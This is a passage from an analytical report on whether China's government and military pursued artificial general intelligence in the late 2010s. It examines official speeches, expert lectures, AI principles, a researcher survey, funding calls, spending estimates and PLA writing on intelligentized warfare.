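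The missing term also doesn't show that Xi had no interest in AGI. According to DigiChina's later forum on the 2025 session, the fullest public account of each session is a Xinhua report. Such reports are summaries that officials have chosen to publish. The report on the earlier session doesn't mention the armed forces either, although the 2017 Plan had openly called for military-civil fusion in AI, so Xinhua could have left out AGI as well.

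The English-language press gave readers an even narrower picture. China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018) opened with Xi's call for AI to give a fresh driving force to economic growth. This fairly describes most of the speech, but someone who read only that report would form a very different idea of what Xi wanted from someone who read only the sentence about "no man's land".

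Other remarks by Xi from the period also focus on applications. In September 2018 he wrote to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI would improve public services and city management. At the Party congress in 2017, and again before the two national science academies in 2018, he called for combining the internet, big data and AI with the "real economy", the part of the economy that produces goods and services. A scientist selected these quotations for a lecture, so they are not a complete record. But he went on to discuss general AI at some length, and a remark by Xi on the subject would have been very useful to him.

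Gao Wen, a Peking University professor, gave the Politburo lecture. He was one of the people Pan had thanked in his AI 2.0 paper, and he sat on the committee advising the government on the 2017 Plan. Xinhua reported that he explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions, but did not say what they were. In the spring of 2018 he had co-written a review with Zheng and colleagues, led by Wu Fei of Zhejiang University, on what China's natural science foundation should support over the next five years. Its main themes were brain-inspired computing, the basic frontiers of AI, and smarter process manufacturing (continuous production, as in steelworks and chemical plants). The abstract does not mention general AI. Gao may have covered similar subjects in his lecture, but this is a guess based on a paper with sixteen authors.

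### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

Tan Tieniu was more explicit in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws between the legislature's annual meetings. Tan was a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs many of the country's research institutes. *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a digest from the Indian research centre CCAS, places the lecture after the committee's session of 26 October 2018, five days before Xi spoke to the Politburo.

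In DigiChina's translation, Tan divides AI into specialised and general. Specialised AI does one clearly defined task, and he said it had already surpassed people in some tests, such as Go and face recognition. His model for general AI was the human brain, because a single brain can see, hear, judge, learn, plan and design, and can apply what it learns from one case to others. "A truly complete AI system should be a general intelligence system," he told the legislators, but work on such systems was "still in its starting phase". He said existing programs were good at perception and learning but very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

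He then listed eight trends in AI development, starting with the move from specialised to general intelligence. He called this move "the inevitable trend of the next generation of AI development" and a hard problem for researchers everywhere. No other statement to a state body in 2018 or 2019 by someone with high official standing came closer to endorsing AGI.

What Tan meant by general AI is less clear than the sentence suggests, because he also called it "strong AI" and "multi-domain intelligence". Strong AI is a very demanding standard if it includes self-awareness, as it did for CESI's drafters. Multi-domain intelligence could describe a program that handles speech, images and text but does not match a person. The legislators may have understood him either way. Tan's comparison with the brain suggests that he meant something close to AGI, and he did not make consciousness a requirement.

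All his evidence for the trend came from abroad. He cited the American government's research plan of October 2016, which he said emphasised research on general AI; Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who wanted to create general AI that could solve all the world's problems; and a general AI laboratory that Microsoft had set up in July 2017 with more than 100 scientists. He did not mention that the American council behind the research plan thought general AI was at least decades away, and he named no Chinese project. As a senior official of the Academy of Sciences, he would probably have known of any large open programme to build AGI, and the lecture was an obvious place to mention it, so his silence is fair evidence that there was none. It is very weak evidence about whether there was a secret programme, because he would not have described one in a lecture that was going to be published.

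Tan also worried about enthusiasm for AI. He called all-round human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal", but said that planners had to set reasonable goals in stages and that unrealistic ones had caused several of the field's past downturns. He complained that local governments, companies and investors had swarmed into AI after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and that some people had exaggerated what it could do for improper gain. His list of public misunderstandings included the beliefs that general intelligence would arrive very quickly and that robots would rule the world within thirty years. He thought real general intelligence needed theory and technology to accumulate over the medium and long term, but gave no date for its arrival.

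Tan's eight recommendations follow more from the caution than from the first trend. He asked for realistic goals, stronger basic research, independence in core technology, better coordination, more trained people, international cooperation, new laws and research on social effects. He did not recommend a programme to build general AI. His closest proposal was a basic research centre combining AI with neuroscience and psychology, so that China could develop its own theories. Tan's employer ran institutes that might have benefited from such a centre, so the proposal may not have been disinterested.

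To show how much China needed basic research, Tan reported a search of journals and leading conferences for keywords that included general intelligence, deep learning, brain-like intelligence and human-machine games. By the academy's standard for high-quality papers, the United States had 1,325 and China had 248. The gap in authors was proportionally smaller, at 4,804 to 2,267. These figures are a poor measure of AGI research in either country, because the search would have counted a paper on deep learning for medical scans the same as one on general intelligence. They do show that Tan, a senior scientist, thought of general intelligence as an ordinary branch of basic research in which China was behind and ought to catch up.

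In early 2019 Tan published a shorter version of the same argument in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory and policy. He again described general AI as at an early stage, and the move towards it as inevitable and a major challenge. The new audience matters more than any new content. Party officials across the country read *Qiushi*, and its editors were evidently content for them to learn that AI would become more general. Neither Tan nor the editors attached a target or a budget to the idea.

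### Two sets of principles and a warning about an arms race

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an alliance of companies also backed them. In a principle on long-term planning, the signatories encouraged continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and called for strategies to ensure that AI would always benefit society and nature.

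The national principles followed in June 2019. They were written by an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up, chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar. The committee had more official standing than the Beijing group, and its language was vaguer. Most of its eight principles covered matters such as fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility. In the last, on "agile governance", the committee asked for continued research into the risks of "more advanced" AI in the future, without using the words "general" or "strong".

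The committee that wrote about "more advanced AI" may have meant AGI, or may have wanted a phrase that would not become outdated. AGI is the more likely meaning, because the Beijing text published a few weeks earlier covers the same kind of long-term risk and names AGI. Both groups were discussing what might go wrong. People may study the dangers of AGI because they want to build it, fear that others will, or have read about it in foreign literature. These texts are good evidence that Chinese specialists took AGI seriously enough to plan for it, but they do little to show that anyone had decided to pursue it.

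The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published a white paper on AI security in September 2018. CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reported that the paper called on the Chinese government to avoid an AI arms race. CNAS also described a senior scholar at a military think tank who privately supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Drones and hacking tools are enough to justify a warning about an arms race, even for someone who doesn't expect AGI. The warning is relevant here mainly because people who now write about an "AI race" with China usually mean a race to AGI, and can easily read that meaning into earlier Chinese texts about weapons.

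### The dispute over strong AI

Chinese scientists disagreed in public about whether anyone should try to build strong AI. The best-known opponent was Zhou Zhihua (Zhi-Hua Zhou), a machine learning specialist at Nanjing University who wrote a best-selling Chinese textbook on the subject. He set out part of his view in a November 2017 *People's Daily* profile, which Nanjing University published in English as *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*. He described two areas of AI. The first, "artificial general intelligence or strong AI", aimed at machines as smart as people or smarter, and was familiar from science fiction films. The second, weak or narrow AI, was what scientists mainly studied, and it imitated particular human abilities to help with everyday work.

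Zhou explained the difference by comparing AI to flight. A hundred years ago, people watched birds and wondered whether they could build something that would let them fly. Research in aerodynamics led to the aeroplane, which flies higher and farther than a bird but is less agile and cannot reproduce. On this view, AI borrows a useful ability from nature and does not need to copy the whole animal. Like Pan, Zhou treated Japan's fifth-generation project as a warning against high expectations.

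In early 2018 he made a stronger case in the journal of the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists. He argued that mainstream researchers had never worked towards strong AI, that progress with existing techniques would not automatically lead to it, and that nobody knew how to begin. He also argued on moral grounds that serious researchers should leave strong AI alone even if it were possible, because a machine with a mind and intentions of its own could threaten people.

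Zhou's practical argument, that nobody knows where to begin, is in slight tension with his moral argument that researchers should not try. If nobody knows how to start, there is little need to tell people not to. Zhou would presumably answer that anyone who expects to succeed is exactly who ought to stop. The moral argument also depends on his definition of strong AI. It applies to a machine with its own will, but has much less force against a broadly capable system without one. In the *People's Daily* profile, Zhou listed faults of machine learning that he wanted to remove, including its need for huge amounts of data and its poor ability to adapt to new surroundings. Removing them would make AI more general, so although he opposed strong AI, he did not oppose everything that might lead to AGI.

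Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was the most prominent defender of trying to build AGI. He rejected the idea that people must understand intelligence before building it, and favoured the "structure first, function later" route that CESI's drafters had also described. This reverses the order in Zhou's account of flight, in which the research came before the aeroplane.

The disagreement was therefore largely about whether engineers could copy the brain's intelligence without understanding it. Supporters of the brain-inspired route could argue that the brain is finite, that instruments for mapping it were improving, and that copying it requires no theory of thought. But without such a theory, engineers can't easily tell which details matter. They might leave out something essential and have no way to find out, or spend decades reproducing chemistry that has nothing to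 do with intelligence. The route also wouldn't reassure anyone who shares Zhou's fear, since a machine copied from a brain would be more likely than a face-recognition program to have wants of its own.

Neither man was speaking for the government, but their dispute shows that in 2018 one leading Chinese scientist was free to call for strong AI and another was free to say researchers should not touch it. That would be a little surprising if the leadership had already made AGI a national goal and expected scientists to agree, but not if it had no settled view. The argument has continued in a new form since the arrival of large language models. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* proposes "trustworthy and usable AI" as the main goal instead of AGI built on such models.

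### What a wider group of researchers thought

There is only limited evidence about how many of Zhou's and Huang's colleagues agreed with either of them. The best is a survey reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). Zeng Yi directs work on AI ethics at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and does research on brain-inspired AI. He and Kang Sun ran the survey from May to July 2021, after the period in question but before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic. They point out that participants at that time were much less familiar with terms such as "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence".

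They collected 1,032 valid questionnaires. Under 30 per cent came from people who studied or developed AI, and the largest group, at 38 per cent, worked in other professions. The survey also included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. The table gives the answers of all respondents and of these 63.

| View of strong AI | All participants | Participants with academic honours |
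|---|---|---|
| It should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| It poses a risk to human existence | 68% | 72% |

Even if everyone who saw no risk to human existence wanted strong AI, at least 45 per cent of all participants must have thought both that it might destroy humanity and that people should develop it. Participants mostly hoped for practical benefits, including higher productivity, relief from dull or dangerous work, and new discoveries. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at about 64 per cent. Zhou's view that researchers should stay away from strong AI was therefore a minority one in this sample, including among the most distinguished participants.

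These figures are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general think. Zeng and Sun put the survey online for anyone to answer and shared it through WeChat posts and groups of friends. People who find strong AI interesting are more likely to open such a questionnaire, and friends of a researcher in brain-inspired AI are probably more sympathetic to strong AI than most. Zeng and Sun also defined strong AI as both human-level AI and superintelligence, so someone who wanted the first and feared the second could not give separate answers.

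More than 76 per cent of the AI researchers and developers thought that strong AI could be achieved, as did 81 per cent of the participants with honours. The most popular choice of date was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that about 89 per cent chose "after 2120" or earlier. They say that 90 per cent of AI scholars in a 2018 survey by the Australian researcher Toby Walsh expected strong AI by around 2109, and suggest from this comparison that Chinese scholars may be less optimistic.

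The comparison does not work because "after 2120" has no end, so the 89 per cent includes everyone who gave any date, however distant. The figure shows only that roughly one participant in ten would not give a date. Among AI researchers and developers, the share who chose a date was also about ten percentage points higher than the share who said that strong AI was possible. Participants could skip questions, which may account for some of this gap, but quite a few seem to have chosen "after 2120" to mean "never".

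Zeng and Sun asked the participants with honours to name the most intelligent animal that an autonomous AI could match by 2030. About 21 per cent chose the fruit fly and 16 per cent the rat. Fewer than 5 per cent, or about three people, chose human beings. If these scientists were giving the government similar advice in 2021, they were telling it that AGI was worth pursuing but would not arrive within the decade. Tan had told the legislators much the same three years earlier.

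### How an adviser's view turns into "Chinese policy"

Tan was advising the legislators, who were there to listen, but a foreign reader could easily mistake his lecture for policy. He spoke in an official setting, began by praising Xi's statements on AI and finished by urging China to become an AI superpower. Someone who came across his sentence about the "inevitable trend" in a quotation could reasonably suppose that the legislature had adopted it. DigiChina's title for its translation, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, correctly presents the officials as the audience.

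The small number of people involved adds to the confusion. Gao Wen advised the government on the 2017 Plan, lectured to the Politburo and helped to write a paper on what the science foundation should support. He could speak either as a professor or as a government adviser, and translations often give only the grander title. A few scientists can also repeat one idea in a lecture, a journal and a set of principles, and make it look as though several parts of the state had reached the same conclusion separately. For example, Huang, by then dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, helped with Zeng's survey, and the academy helped to recruit its distinguished participants.

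Tan and Xi spoke within a week of each other. Both wanted original research, Chinese control of core technology, closer ties between AI and industry, more trained people, and laws to deal with the risks. Most of this was already in the 2017 Plan, so Xi need not have taken any of it from Tan. But Tan put the move to general AI first in his list of trends, and Xinhua's report of Xi's speech does not mention it. This suggests that at the end of October 2018 it was still an adviser's idea rather than policy.

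In November 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, profiled a scientist who associated AGI with science fiction. The profile does not show that Beijing had no interest in AGI, just as Tan's comments in *Qiushi* do not show that it did. Both publications belong to the Party, but the scientists were giving their own opinions rather than the Party line.

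## What the state paid for

Tan Tieniu's statement to legislators that general AI was inevitable did not commit anyone to pay for it. The officials who wrote calls for research proposals had to decide what research they wanted, how much to spend and what the winning teams should deliver.

### One megaproject and many older programmes

In the 2017 Plan, the State Council described its AI research projects as "1+N". The "1" was the new AI megaproject, and the "N" was the AI research in all the other national programmes.

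The megaproject covered essentially the five research directions of Pan Yunhe's AI 2.0, from big-data intelligence to autonomous systems, plus matching technologies such as knowledge engines and the control of unmanned vehicles. DigiChina's English translation describes the "1" as "mega-projects", in the plural, which could make the project seem much larger.

Brain-inspired computing was in the "N", as part of a separate megaproject on brain science that the State Council had announced in 2016, before the AI megaproject existed. The "N" also included quantum computing, robots, big data, high-performance computing and chips, as well as a deep-sea station and smart farm machinery, where the drafters wanted AI to be used. The drafters asked the National Natural Science Foundation to support scientists' free exploration of the field.

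The research that Chinese policy most often connected with general intelligence was outside the AI megaproject and shared a budget with neuroscience and medicine. Counting only the AI megaproject therefore misses this research, but counting the whole of the "N" would include spending on chips and tractors. The State Council gave no total budget for either part. It told officials to make full use of existing funds and facilities and to draw in money from companies and investors, which suggests that much of the spending would not be new.

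### The first call for proposals

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidelines for the megaproject's first round, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*. It offered about 870 million yuan of state money (roughly 126 million dollars) for 16 research tasks. Seven were in basic theory, seven in technologies for major national needs, and two in sensors and chips. Teams applying for the technology tasks had to raise at least as much from other sources as the state provided, and teams applying for the sensor and chip tasks had to raise at least twice as much.

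The ministry planned to fund up to three projects for each theory task and up to two for each of the others, for a total of at most 39. If it funded all 39, the average project would have received about 22 million yuan over three to five years, shared among as many as ten institutions. This is a sensible way to support many professors, but it spreads the money too thinly for a concentrated attempt at one very difficult goal.

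None of the 16 tasks covers 通用人工智能 (general AI). The omission is more informative than usual because the ministry drew on the topics in the 2017 Plan, so its tasks can be compared with that list. The last two topics under big-data intelligence in Box 1 of the plan were decision-making under incomplete information and the mathematics of general AI. The ministry gave only the first its own task, which covered economic behaviour and contests between people and machines.

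Several tasks still called for more general abilities. For one on reasoning across different media, the ministry wanted teams to build a knowledge graph with a billion or more entries and find a way to get from directed reasoning to "general reasoning" (通用推理). They were meant to produce a "human-like" reasoning system for managing media content and analysing medical data. Another task called for a "generalisable" engine that could learn specialist knowledge and answer questions at least as well as the average professional, but the ministry only required a trial in one or two fields. A theory task on cause and effect combined common sense, formal logic and "intuitive insight" (直觉顿悟). A general system would need abilities like these, and scientists who wanted AGI could have applied in good faith, but the ministry was asking for much less than AGI.

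It also seems to have toned down at least one task before publication. In the draft for comment (*征求意见稿*), a task on perception in changing surroundings aimed for "general-type perceptual intelligence" (通用型感知智能), which the final version changed to "adaptive" perceptual intelligence. Perhaps a reviewer thought "general" was too ambitious, or an editor wanted the aim to match the task's title, which already contained "adaptive". Even in the draft, the task covered only perception, for example a vision system that keeps working when the light or scene changes.

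The ministry reused the title, with a new year, for its 2020 guidelines, its 2021 guidelines and its 2022 guidelines.

| Round | State money (yuan) | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million | 16 |
| 2020 | 560 million | 22 |
| 2021 | 534 million | 21 |
| 2022 | 472 million | 16 |

The four rounds total about 2.4 billion yuan. Each was smaller than the one before, whereas a government in a hurry would normally increase funding. The 2021 round included a system for diagnosing livestock diseases, for which applicants had to provide four yuan for every one from the state.

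By 2020, officials were also bringing brain-inspired methods into the AI megaproject. The proposed guidelines for that year's first batch of projects (*2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*) began with neural networks modelled on the structure of the brain. The winning team would have to build a model that could learn and remember, using roughly a tenth of the usual labelled data. The model would need about a million neurons or more, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

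The ministry marked the 2022 guidelines as visible only to registered users of the national science information system, although a copy with Peking University's watermark is on the open web. Restricting access to a call for proposals is much less drastic than hiding a programme, and the ministry may have had routine administrative reasons for it. But the restriction shows that the publicly available calls may not be a complete record.

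### Products and universities

Other ministries had their own plans for AI. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020 set exact targets for products. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) translates the plan into English.

| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition | Over 97% detection and over 90% correct identification in complex moving scenes |
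| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy, and over 92% from five metres away |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85% accuracy |
| Medical imaging | Detection of over 95% of common diseases, with under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives |
| Chips for training neural networks | 128 trillion calculations a second |
| Smart televisions | Over 90% of the market |

Officials also wanted camera mounts on consumer drones to be accurate to 0.005 degrees. Some of the targets were less precise than they looked. A system that misses fewer than 1 per cent of cases detects over 99 per cent of them, so the medical figures are consistent only if the 95 per cent refers to the range of diseases. The chip target was modest, since Nvidia's V100 already offered about that speed in 2017.

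Every product in the plan does one kind of job, and a firm could meet all of the targets without making AI more general. This isn't surprising, because the industry ministry was responsible for manufacturing, and it is little evidence of what other parts of the state wanted. But these were the AI goals that officials could check in 2020.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) is closer to basic science. The ministry told universities to work on all eight fields of theory in the 2017 Plan, including brain-inspired and quantum computing, and to combine AI with brain science, cognitive science and psychology. It wanted progress on "intuitive cognition" and on models that generalise well and transfer what they learn. By 2030, universities were to be the main force behind China's position as a world centre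 of AI.

Anyone hoping for AGI in the long run would want universities to do these things, but so would anyone who only thought China had too few AI researchers. Much of the plan addresses that shortage, with new degree courses, textbooks, online teaching and exchanges with industry. It does not set AGI as a goal. The phrase "key general-purpose technologies" in CSET's English translation probably means "shared" technologies, as in Box 2 of the 2017 Plan.

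### The research closest to AGI

Chinese neuroscientists had been planning a national brain project for years. In 2016 Mu-ming Poo and colleagues described the design of the China Brain Project in the journal *Neuron* as "one body, two wings". The body was basic research on how circuits of neurons produce thought and perception. One wing was the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, and the other was brain-inspired computing. The researchers expected the project to run from 2016 to 2030.

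The Ministry of Science and Technology issued the project's first national call only in September 2021, offering about 3.1 billion yuan, more than all four rounds of the AI megaproject combined. A 2022 report in *Science* put the budget at about 5 billion yuan for the five years to 2025. The money had to cover dementia, mental illness and experiments on monkeys as well as computing, so the amount for anything like AGI was much smaller.

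The main national project for the brain-inspired route did not start paying for research until four years after the 2017 Plan. This delay is some of the best evidence against an urgent AGI programme in the late 2010s. Some work went ahead without the project, as Beijing and Shanghai opened their own brain research centres in 2018 and scientists could apply for ordinary grants. Arguments among scientists and ministries over priorities could explain the delay, but a leadership that badly wanted the results would probably have settled those arguments sooner.

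The most striking result came from a team led by Shi Luping at Tsinghua University. Their paper, "Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture", by Pei, Deng and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in August 2019. It described two general approaches to AGI, one from computer science and one from neuroscience. The artificial neurons in deep learning networks pass numbers to each other, while those in more brain-like networks pass brief pulses, or spikes, whose timing carries information. The two kinds of network normally need different hardware, which the team thought was holding AGI back.

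Tianjic could run both. It had 156 cores, with about 40,000 artificial neurons and 10 million connections in total, and its designers could set the cores to handle numbers, spikes or a mixture. They tested the chip on a bicycle with no rider. One network detected a person ahead, while others tracked the person, recognised spoken commands and kept the bicycle upright. Another network combined their results to select the bicycle's actions. All of these networks ran on one chip at the same time.

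The experiment is good evidence that Tianjic was general-purpose hardware, a single efficient chip that could run very different kinds of network together. The bicycle had a handful of separate skills and the team had prepared a network for each, so the experiment is not evidence that combining networks produces general intelligence.

The paper's title is stronger evidence of interest in AGI than the bicycle is. Writing in a very prominent journal, a team at one of China's leading public universities named AGI as the goal of its work and evidently expected no trouble. But researchers also choose titles to attract attention, and a chip that runs several kinds of neural network would have been worth building even without that goal.

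The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which released the Beijing AI Principles, opened in November 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu. Its early research themes included the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, language processing, chips and the neural basis of cognition. Any large computer science department might have had similar themes, except perhaps the last. But with Huang Tiejun as dean, the people running the academy were at least comfortable with the goal of AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was not founded until 2020.

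### How much the government spent on AI altogether

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that China's central and local governments spent roughly 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan (2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars) on AI research and development in 2018.

No published Chinese budget had a line for AI research, so analysts estimated AI's share of the finance ministry's figures for all research. For basic research, they searched a database of National Natural Science Foundation grants for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the foundation's grant money. The foundation's own figures for its main programme gave 1.2 per cent for AI, or 3.2 per cent with automation included.

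For applied research and development, they used 40 calls from the National Key R&D Programmes, which describe 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 were about AI on a strict definition, and 85 on a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems. They rounded AI's share of the money to between 3 and 10 per cent, applied these shares to the finance ministry's totals, and added a very rough figure for defence.

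Acharya and Arnold gave the total "very low certainty", warned readers to rely only on its order of magnitude, and asked them not to cite the component figures separately. The calls did not give a sum for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that every sub-project in a programme received the same amount and was either entirely about AI or not about AI at all. They used calls issued between October 2018 and August 2019 to estimate spending in 2018. They also left megaprojects out of the calculation of AI's share because public data on them were too patchy, which excluded the one national project devoted to AI. This probably matters little, because the project's first round, spread over three to five years, was worth between 1 and 2 per cent of even the lowest estimate for 2018.

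The estimate is most useful as evidence against very large figures. Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, and their result is of the same order as American plans. The US government announced nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research in the 2020 financial year, and one count put the Pentagon's plans at $4 billion. Basic research, which would have included most work on AGI in 2018, was a small fraction of the Chinese total.

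The range of spending estimates is too wide to rule out a small AGI programme. Spending of 100 million yuan a year would have kept several good laboratories going, but it would have been less than 1 per cent of the lowest estimate.

### Who decided where the money went

Many foreign analysts have described China's approach to AI as "top-down", with leaders in Beijing setting a goal and everyone else working towards it. If that were true, leaders who wanted AGI could simply have ordered the country to pursue it. Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that the description is wrong and that local governments and companies did most of the driving. (He is not the Zeng Yi who ran the survey on strong AI.)

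His main evidence is the order of events. In 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its plan, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans. All 14 announced more after 2017, and he thinks some of these were old plans that officials renamed to get central money for things they were already doing. Local governments competed for the same companies with tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies, and held rival conferences with the same famous guests.

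Local governments' targets show how little coordination there was. Eleven provinces and cities set 2020 targets for the core AI industry totalling 344 billion yuan, more than double the State Council's national target. Shanghai alone aimed for 100 billion. One estimate put the industry's actual size nationwide at 57 billion yuan in 2019.

Companies mattered even more than provinces. Triolo and Goodrich described the government as "riding a wave" of private development. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four firms to a "national team": Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. All four were already working in these fields, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take the credit. They also judged that no government organisation, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, could match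 the big companies' research facilities.

Investors put 148 billion yuan into Chinese AI businesses in 2018, according to figures that Jinghan Zeng cites. That is more than twice Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate for government research spending, although investment in a business pays for much more than research. Investment fell by about a third in 2019, to 97 billion yuan. Investors who wanted a return within a few years had little reason to choose AGI over face recognition.

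Zeng pushes his argument a little too far. One of his examples of an early provincial AI plan is Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", so his count may depend on the same loose use of "AI" that he criticises in companies. Most of his evidence is about industry and subsidies, but the science ministry still set the megaproject's research tasks centrally. He makes a strong case against the idea that the whole country was pursuing AGI on orders from Beijing, but his evidence is much less relevant to whether a single ministry, or the army, was paying a few laboratories to work on it.

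### From announcement to spending

Colvin, Babou and colleagues wrote *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (2019) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. They said that Chinese governments had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much of the money they were actually spending, who was providing it and who was receiving it.

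Guidance funds appear to have spent far less on AI than their targets suggested. In a typical fund, a government promises a little of its own money, invites companies and investors to add much more, and invests the total in businesses. Acharya and Arnold listed 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other advanced technologies, with targets totalling 628 billion dollars. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, and at that rate these 48 would have raised at most 209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in 2018, which would be unusually fast, they would have spent about 40 billion that year on technologies of every kind. On generous assumptions, between 2 and 8 billion of this went to AI businesses, and only part of that went on research. Fund managers often preferred established companies and industrial parks, because they gained little if a risky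 start-up succeeded.

Double counting can inflate the totals further. A team that won 10 million yuan for a chip project in the 2018 round had to find another 20 million elsewhere. If a city government supplied it from a local AI fund, the city could report the 20 million as part of its fund, and the team could report it again as part of a 30-million-yuan project budget. The "1+N" structure can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale, since many of the "N" programmes had their own budgets before anyone described them as part of an AI plan.

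Foreign commentators have also made errors. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, and her method is not public. Commentators then compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's $4 billion for AI research, which made China look far ahead even though the two figures were not comparable.

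Even the money that governments did pay out did not always fund AI. Zeng quotes a 2018 Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of Chinese AI companies were fake, and that such companies had used the label to get state subsidies. The range is too loose to be a measurement, but the complaint was common.

The same incentive could also hide work on AGI. In 2018 a company could win subsidies by calling its product AI, but none of these ministries offered anything extra for calling it general AI. A scientist who wanted to build a general system would have done better to describe it as cross-media reasoning or brain-inspired computing. Searching funding records from these years for "general AI" will therefore tend to miss relevant projects, while counting everything labelled "brain-inspired" will include unrelated ones.

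## What the military record shows

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed forces, funded AI research alongside China's civilian ministries. It had its own laboratories and budget, and it disclosed less of its work than the ministries did. *Battlefield Singularity*, by the American analyst Elsa Kania (2017), is the most thorough survey of the PLA's thinking at the time. It draws on Chinese military journals, patents, official plans and press reports.

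She wrote in a footnote that by "AI" she meant narrow rather than general AI, so her report can't show that the PLA had no interest in AGI. But she recorded the boldest ideas she found among Chinese officers, and these are a fair guide to how far their ambitions went. She also found no formal PLA strategy for AI and warned that officers probably disagreed.

### Intelligentized warfare

PLA planners divide modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant armoured vehicles and other modern platforms. Informatization (信息化), from the 1990s, meant networking these platforms and winning wars by controlling information. Intelligentization (智能化) means adding AI and autonomous systems to both. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) traces the third stage to China's 2015 defence white paper. It counts keywords in nine white papers and concludes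 that intelligentization was starting to displace the other two stages as a guiding idea by 2019. The 2019 white paper described intelligentized war as only just coming into view.

The PLA was still catching up on the earlier stages of modernization. It announced only in 2020 that it had "basically achieved" mechanization, and some units were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones.

"Intelligentized" sounds more ambitious than the Chinese term it translates, 智能化. As Kania points out, it can also be translated as "smart", and Chinese writers use it for household devices as well as drones. The term does not imply general intelligence. The official PLA dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which is a demanding but narrow task.

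PLA writers mostly discussed AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, simulation and command. In June 2017 a state-owned electronics company, CETC, flew a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones, up from 67 the previous November. Officers wanted software to sort satellite images and sensor data for intelligence analysis, because informatization had given commanders more data than they could use.

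The PLA was interested in simulation partly because it lacked recent combat experience. Hu Xiaofeng, a general at its National Defense University, wanted to put an artificial enemy into computerized war games. In September 2017 a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0, which like AlphaGo played a game with fixed rules, beat teams of people 7 to 1 at a national war-gaming final held at the university.

### Whether the PLA wanted an artificial commander

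AlphaGo seems to have impressed the PLA more than it impressed Pan Yunhe and the other civilian advisers. Senior officers held seminars on it, and the Joint Staff Department, which helps run operations, wrote that AlphaGo had shown the "tremendous potential" of AI in command and planning. One commentator compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

Researchers also studied Deep Green, a 2000s project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted software that would suggest courses of action to a commander and predict their outcomes. At China's National University of Defense Technology, Liu Zhong had led work on command software since 2006, and by December 2015 some units had reportedly received a new system on at least a trial basis. Chinese reports praised it as an "external brain", again using "brain" to mean control software. Kania found too little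 detail to say how much AI the system contained.

The PLA's interest in using AI for command is the best reason to think it wanted something like AGI. A commander has to deal with supplies, weather, morale, politics and enemy deception. A machine that could replace one would need very broad abilities, even if its designers didn't call it AGI.

But most PLA writers wanted a machine to advise the commander. They described software that would process information and recommend plans, and thought the creative side of command was still beyond automation. They also complained about a lack of data, since complete records were hard to collect even for their own forces, let alone an enemy's. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the PLA), expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid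 of human and machine, which was close to Pan's view. Liu was perhaps the officer with the most influence over the PLA's long-term research.

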